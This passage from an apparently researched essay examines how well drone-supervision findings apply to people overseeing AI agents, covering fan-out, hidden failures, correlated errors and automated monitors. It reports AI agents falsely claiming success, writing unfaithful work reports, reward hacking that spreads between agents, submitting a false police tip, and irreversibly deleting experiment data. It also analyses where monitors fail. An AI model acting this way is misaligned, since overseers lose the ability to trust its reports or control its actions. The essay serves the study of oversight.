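Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, similarly warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. Their framework for organizations doesn't measure the point at which this happens.

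### Two months to notice, 35 seconds to stop

Real incidents can show how long a problem goes unnoticed when nobody has planted it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

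OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The two-month figure from Philadelphia comes from a different company and measures a different stage. The total time an agent keeps causing harm is the time people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. Two months is about 150,000 times as long as 35 seconds, so even an instant stop button would have changed almost nothing in a case like Philadelphia.

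The two months include time for reporting, so Anthropic may have noticed the tip somewhat sooner. Even a supervisor who noticed immediately could have been too late, because sending a web form takes less than a second. Halting an agent quickly limits harm that builds up, such as the deletion of thousands of files, but a single irreversible action has to be stopped before it happens.

### What nobody has measured

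None of these experiments covered a full working shift. The sessions in the ParallelPilot study lasted 80 minutes, including instructions and interviews. Yet according to Anthropic, Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. Researchers don't know whether these users catch fewer errors in the seventh hour of a shift than in the first.

Few studies have tracked people supervising AI for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. Three months is long enough to see how the work changes, but eight people are too few to reliably estimate rates of burnout or missed errors. Conklin and colleagues mention one long-term study, from 2025, of security analysts working with language models in a live operations centre. It found that the analysts used the models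 more to make sense of events than to reach final decisions, but this doesn't show how well they supervised the models.

The largest gap in this research is how the share of errors people catch changes with the number of agents they supervise. Dissanayake and colleagues measured caught errors with one agent. Long and colleagues let people run several agents but didn't measure caught errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also concerns a single agent, whose work people checked after it had finished. To fill the gap, researchers would have to randomly assign people to supervise, say, one, two, four or eight agents, and hide the same proportion of errors in the agents' work for each group.

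Such an experiment would take a lot of supervisors' time if errors were realistically rare. Suppose one piece of work in 200 contains a serious hidden error, and a supervisor reviews 60 pieces a day. The supervisor will meet such an error about once every three days, so collecting 100 errors would take more than 330 days of work for each number of agents tested. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, which kept the experiment short but gave people far more reason to be suspicious than a reliable agent would. Companies could avoid this problem by planting harmless errors in ordinary work, much as Anthropic changed one permission request per session, and recording how many agents each person was running at the time.

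## Which drone findings carry over to AI agents?

A drone finding applies to AI agents only if the conditions that produced it also exist when people supervise agents. Most findings about attention and trust carry over at least in part, because the supervisor is a person in both cases. The fleet sizes that people managed are a much worse guide, because they depended on operators being able to see problems and on vehicles that mostly broke down separately.

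### Fan-out for agents

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and a person then needs 10 minutes to review the result. If neglect time is the agent's working time and interaction time is the review time, fan-out is 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents. Each agent takes up a quarter of the reviewer's time, so the 70 percent planning limit would allow only two agents. The numbers here and in the variations below are illustrative.

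| Change to the agent | Works alone | Review | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| Works twice as fast | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5 |
| Does twice as much per run, and review takes twice as long | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 |
| Does twice as much per run, and review takes no longer | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 |

A faster agent lowers fan-out because it needs a review sooner. The reviewer can still check only six pieces of work an hour, so once the reviewer is fully busy, the extra speed doesn't increase the amount of reviewed work. Four of the faster agents running without a break would finish 16 pieces an hour, leaving the reviewer less than four minutes to check each.

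Longer runs raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than the work. This is possible when a reviewer can run the same automatic tests on a large change as on a small one. But a reviewer who has to read everything will need about twice as long to review twice as much work.

Wing's pilots could each supervise an average of 76 drones because they didn't have to inspect every delivery. The OFFSET commanders had a support team and could accept losing cheap robots. An organization might come close to these conditions if it sent a hundred agents to search separate documents and could tolerate a few failures, but not if a person had to approve every result.

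### Failures that look like success

In the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings, a warning appeared next to a robot's button when the robot had reached its goal or needed help with an object. No warning meant that the software had judged the robot's progress satisfactory. Operators could therefore usually see when a robot's neglect time had ended. A drone that drifts off course also shows up on a map, although the operator has to look. By contrast, when an AI agent writes a wrong but plausible report, the operator may see no sign that anything needs attention.

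*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. In 84.1 percent of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct. Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. In software engineering, 3 percent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40 percent of those that followed a wrong one. A reviewer who looks only at the end of a run may therefore see competent work and miss the early error it was built on.

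Agents' own reports don't reliably reveal such failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where an agent might tell a customer it had issued a refund when the database showed none. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of their failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but in 3 percent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that an independent check helps, although the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

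Of the user-reported failures classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3 percent involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds. A supervisor who reads only the report is in a similar position to the ground commander in Uruzgan, who relied on a drone crew's account of video he couldn't see. Unlike the commander, though, the supervisor can usually open the files to check the work.

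Hidden failures make neglect time hard to measure, because it ends when the work falls below standard, not when the agent reports back. Suppose the 30-minute agent makes a fatal mistake after 5 minutes. It then works for another 25 minutes before the review, so its wait time is 25 minutes. For runs like this, the version of the formula with wait time gives:

5/(10 + 25) + 1 = 1.1

If one run in ten goes wrong this way, average neglect time falls to 27.5 minutes and average wait time is 2.5 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 3.2. The drop from 4 is modest, but this calculation assumes that every review catches the mistake. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed fewer than half of the silent defects. When a reviewer misses a mistake, the wait continues until somebody else discovers it. A manager who knows only how long the runs and reviews took would still calculate a fan-out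 of 4.

### When agents fail together

The fan-out formula, as Cummings and Mitchell used it, assumes the vehicles are independent. This was a simplification even for drones, since one network failure could disrupt a whole OFFSET swarm. The assumption fits agents built on the same model even less well, because they share its blind spots.

Suppose each of 20 agents has a 5 percent chance of failing on a given day, so that one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, five or more agents will fail on the same day only about once in 390 days. If all the failures have a common cause, the average is still one a day, but all 20 agents fail together on one day in 20 and none fail on the other 19. A supervisor with only enough time to handle one failure a day would be overwhelmed when all 20 fail.

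In experiments with AI-written software, programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran each on the same million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so different agents could misunderstand the same instruction.

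Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all the programs.

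Buying models from different companies helps but doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Agreement between agents can falsely reassure a supervisor, as the analysts' agreement reassured the Predator pilot in Uruzgan.

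One advantage of shared failures is that a supervisor who finds a fault in one agent's work knows what to look for in the others', and correcting one instruction may fix it in all of them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another, which the drones in the fan-out experiments couldn't do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the test.

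In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% | |
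| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the first | 70% | 32% if the first record had been empty |
| In networks of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% of the other agents |

The result for rejected cheats matters most to a supervisor. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Someone who rejects an agent's cheat may therefore also need to find out which other agents have read it, whereas an operator who redirects a circling drone doesn't have to worry that other drones have learned to circle.

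Early warnings worked better than late ones. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments didn't test this.

The percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Honest agents always failed the faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 80 percent of the agents used the same model, and another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments are strong evidence that copying can happen, but a company would need to test its own agents to learn how much it should worry.

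### What makes agents easier to supervise

A drone waiting for its operator keeps using fuel and may fly into danger, but a paused agent usually loses only time. A long queue may therefore delay an agent's work without damaging it. Supervisors can also use logs to review actions that nobody noticed at the time. Logs can make handovers easier too, although the new supervisor still has to understand them.

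Automatic tests are another advantage. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake still completed 72 percent of software tasks but only 19 percent of computer-use tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback such as failing tests, which helped the software agents correct their mistakes. Many other jobs lack such feedback. Reid and colleagues give the example of legal work, which a qualified practitioner has to assess.

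Supervisors can often undo an agent's work by restoring an earlier version of a file, but in an audit by Rahman and colleagues, 75 percent of the 65 unsafe actions found were irreversible. In one run, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, destroying weeks of computation. The task was still scored as solved on the benchmark. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop buttons and rollbacks may not help in such cases. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent asks for permission only after an irreversible action.

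*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) suggests enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, so that a forbidden action cannot run whatever the agent decides. For example, an agent without permission to delete files can't destroy an experiment by deleting its data, even if its supervisor is asleep.

The post-traumatic symptoms that drone crews developed after seeing bystanders killed mostly don't carry over, except perhaps to military uses, because most people who supervise agents don't watch anyone die. Exhaustion could carry over, because its main causes among crews were long hours, changing shifts and understaffing. A programmer who starts agents when it suits them doesn't work under those conditions, but a small team supervising AI customer-service agents day and night might.

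### What makes agents harder to supervise

An agent can take hundreds of actions while its supervisor reads one report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who reviews every action may miss the one that matters. These conditions closely match those of the vigilance experiments. Agents also create the conditions for automation bias, because they are usually right and checking them takes effort. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through.

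The finding about boredom carries over less directly. The MIT volunteers had almost nothing useful to do for four hours, whereas a programmer waiting for an agent can do other work or start another agent. This avoids boredom but divides the programmer's attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 25.2 percent of surveyed software practitioners said their attention to agents was limited or had declined. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

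Variety makes each review slower. A drone operator may deal with the same few kinds of alert all day, while someone supervising agents may go from a database change to a contract and then to a sales forecast. If remembering the details of each task adds 5 minutes to a 10-minute review, fan-out falls from 4 to 3. A 2-minute check halfway through each 30-minute run would also lower fan-out, from 4 to 3.5, but it might catch an early error before the agent builds on it.

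The supervisor may also lack the expertise to judge the work. Reaper crews train on the aircraft they fly, but a manager can ask an agent for a statistical analysis that the manager couldn't do or check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which oversight was hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. More rest wouldn't give a supervisor the knowledge needed to verify such work.

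Better displays don't supply that knowledge either. The dashboard built by Long and colleagues made it easier to see which agents needed attention, but some users felt less familiar with the code after the tool took over tracking they had done themselves. Marked values on drone displays similarly helped operators notice faults but not find their causes.

### Would better agents and automated monitors solve the problem?

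Some of these difficulties might disappear if agents made fewer mistakes and software checked their work. An automated monitor can read every step without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than the human testers did. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who already use agents to detect when other agents are stuck and to review their code.

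Specialized monitors look especially promising. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find the first mistake in a run. Using it to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised the success rate on one set of computer tasks from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. Advani's simple detectors found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best general-purpose AI judge when both flagged the same share of runs for human review.

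Monitors can greatly reduce how much work a supervisor has to review. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, and 20 contain a serious fault. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the faulty tasks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones would flag 18 faulty tasks and 49 sound ones. The supervisor would review 67 tasks instead of 1,000, and more than a quarter of those 67 would contain a serious fault.

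But two faulty tasks would remain among the 933 that the monitor passed. If the supervisor rechecked 50 of these a day, the sample would include a missed fault only about once every nine days. That is a much harder vigilance task than the original, and the remaining faults may also be harder to recognize.

Better agents could make the alarms less believable. If the agents produced only 2 faulty tasks a day, the same monitor would flag about 2 faulty tasks and 50 sound ones, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. A more accurate monitor would help, but someone would still have to measure its accuracy and decide how many missed faults to accept.

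The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses faults at random. If it shares the agent's blind spots, it will tend to miss the same kinds of fault every time. Rahman and colleagues tested six general-purpose models as judges, and they did poorly. The best found the first mistake in only 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed computer-use runs. Newer models may do better, but capability alone doesn't make a monitor independent. *GURU* recommends a different kind of check, such as fixed rules and validated physics, with a person able to override the system. Such checks are better suited to requirements like an aircraft's minimum height than to requirements like a report's fairness.

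*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it. Vaid's reviewer, for example, rejected almost every cheat but didn't stop the cheating from spreading.

For low-stakes work, a company could reasonably accept the two missed faults and not have anyone look for them. Where a missed fault could be catastrophic, people must supervise the monitors as well as handle the cases the monitors pass on. Automated monitoring is worth using there, since missing two faults is much better than missing 20, but it still requires attentive and knowledgeable people.

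### Finding by finding

| Drone finding | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People accept too much from automation that is usually right | Well | Agents are usually right, and checking them takes effort |
| People miss rare signals among harmless events | Well | Dangerous actions are rare, although logs allow a second look |
| Doubts get lost when people rely on summaries | Well | Agents' reports can hide failures, but supervisors can often check the original work |
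| Extra viewers help little if they share the same assumption | Well | Agents and AI monitors can share blind spots |
| The fan-out formula helps estimate capacity | In part | It shows the cost of review time but can't account for faults that reviewers miss |
| People look away when little happens | In part | Supervisors can do other work, which divides their attention instead |
| A new operator starts with less awareness | In part | Logs preserve the history, but the new supervisor still has to understand it |
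| Alerts and status displays help people notice problems | In part | They can show that an agent is stuck but often not that its answer is wrong |
| Group commands save work | In part | One instruction can start many agents, but each result may need its own review |
| Long hours, changing shifts and understaffing exhaust people | In part | A round-the-clock service may create these conditions, while many individual users avoid them |
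| One person can supervise a particular number of vehicles | Poorly | Agents' tasks, review times and hidden or shared failures are too different |
| Watching people die causes lasting distress | Poorly | Most supervisors of agents never see this |
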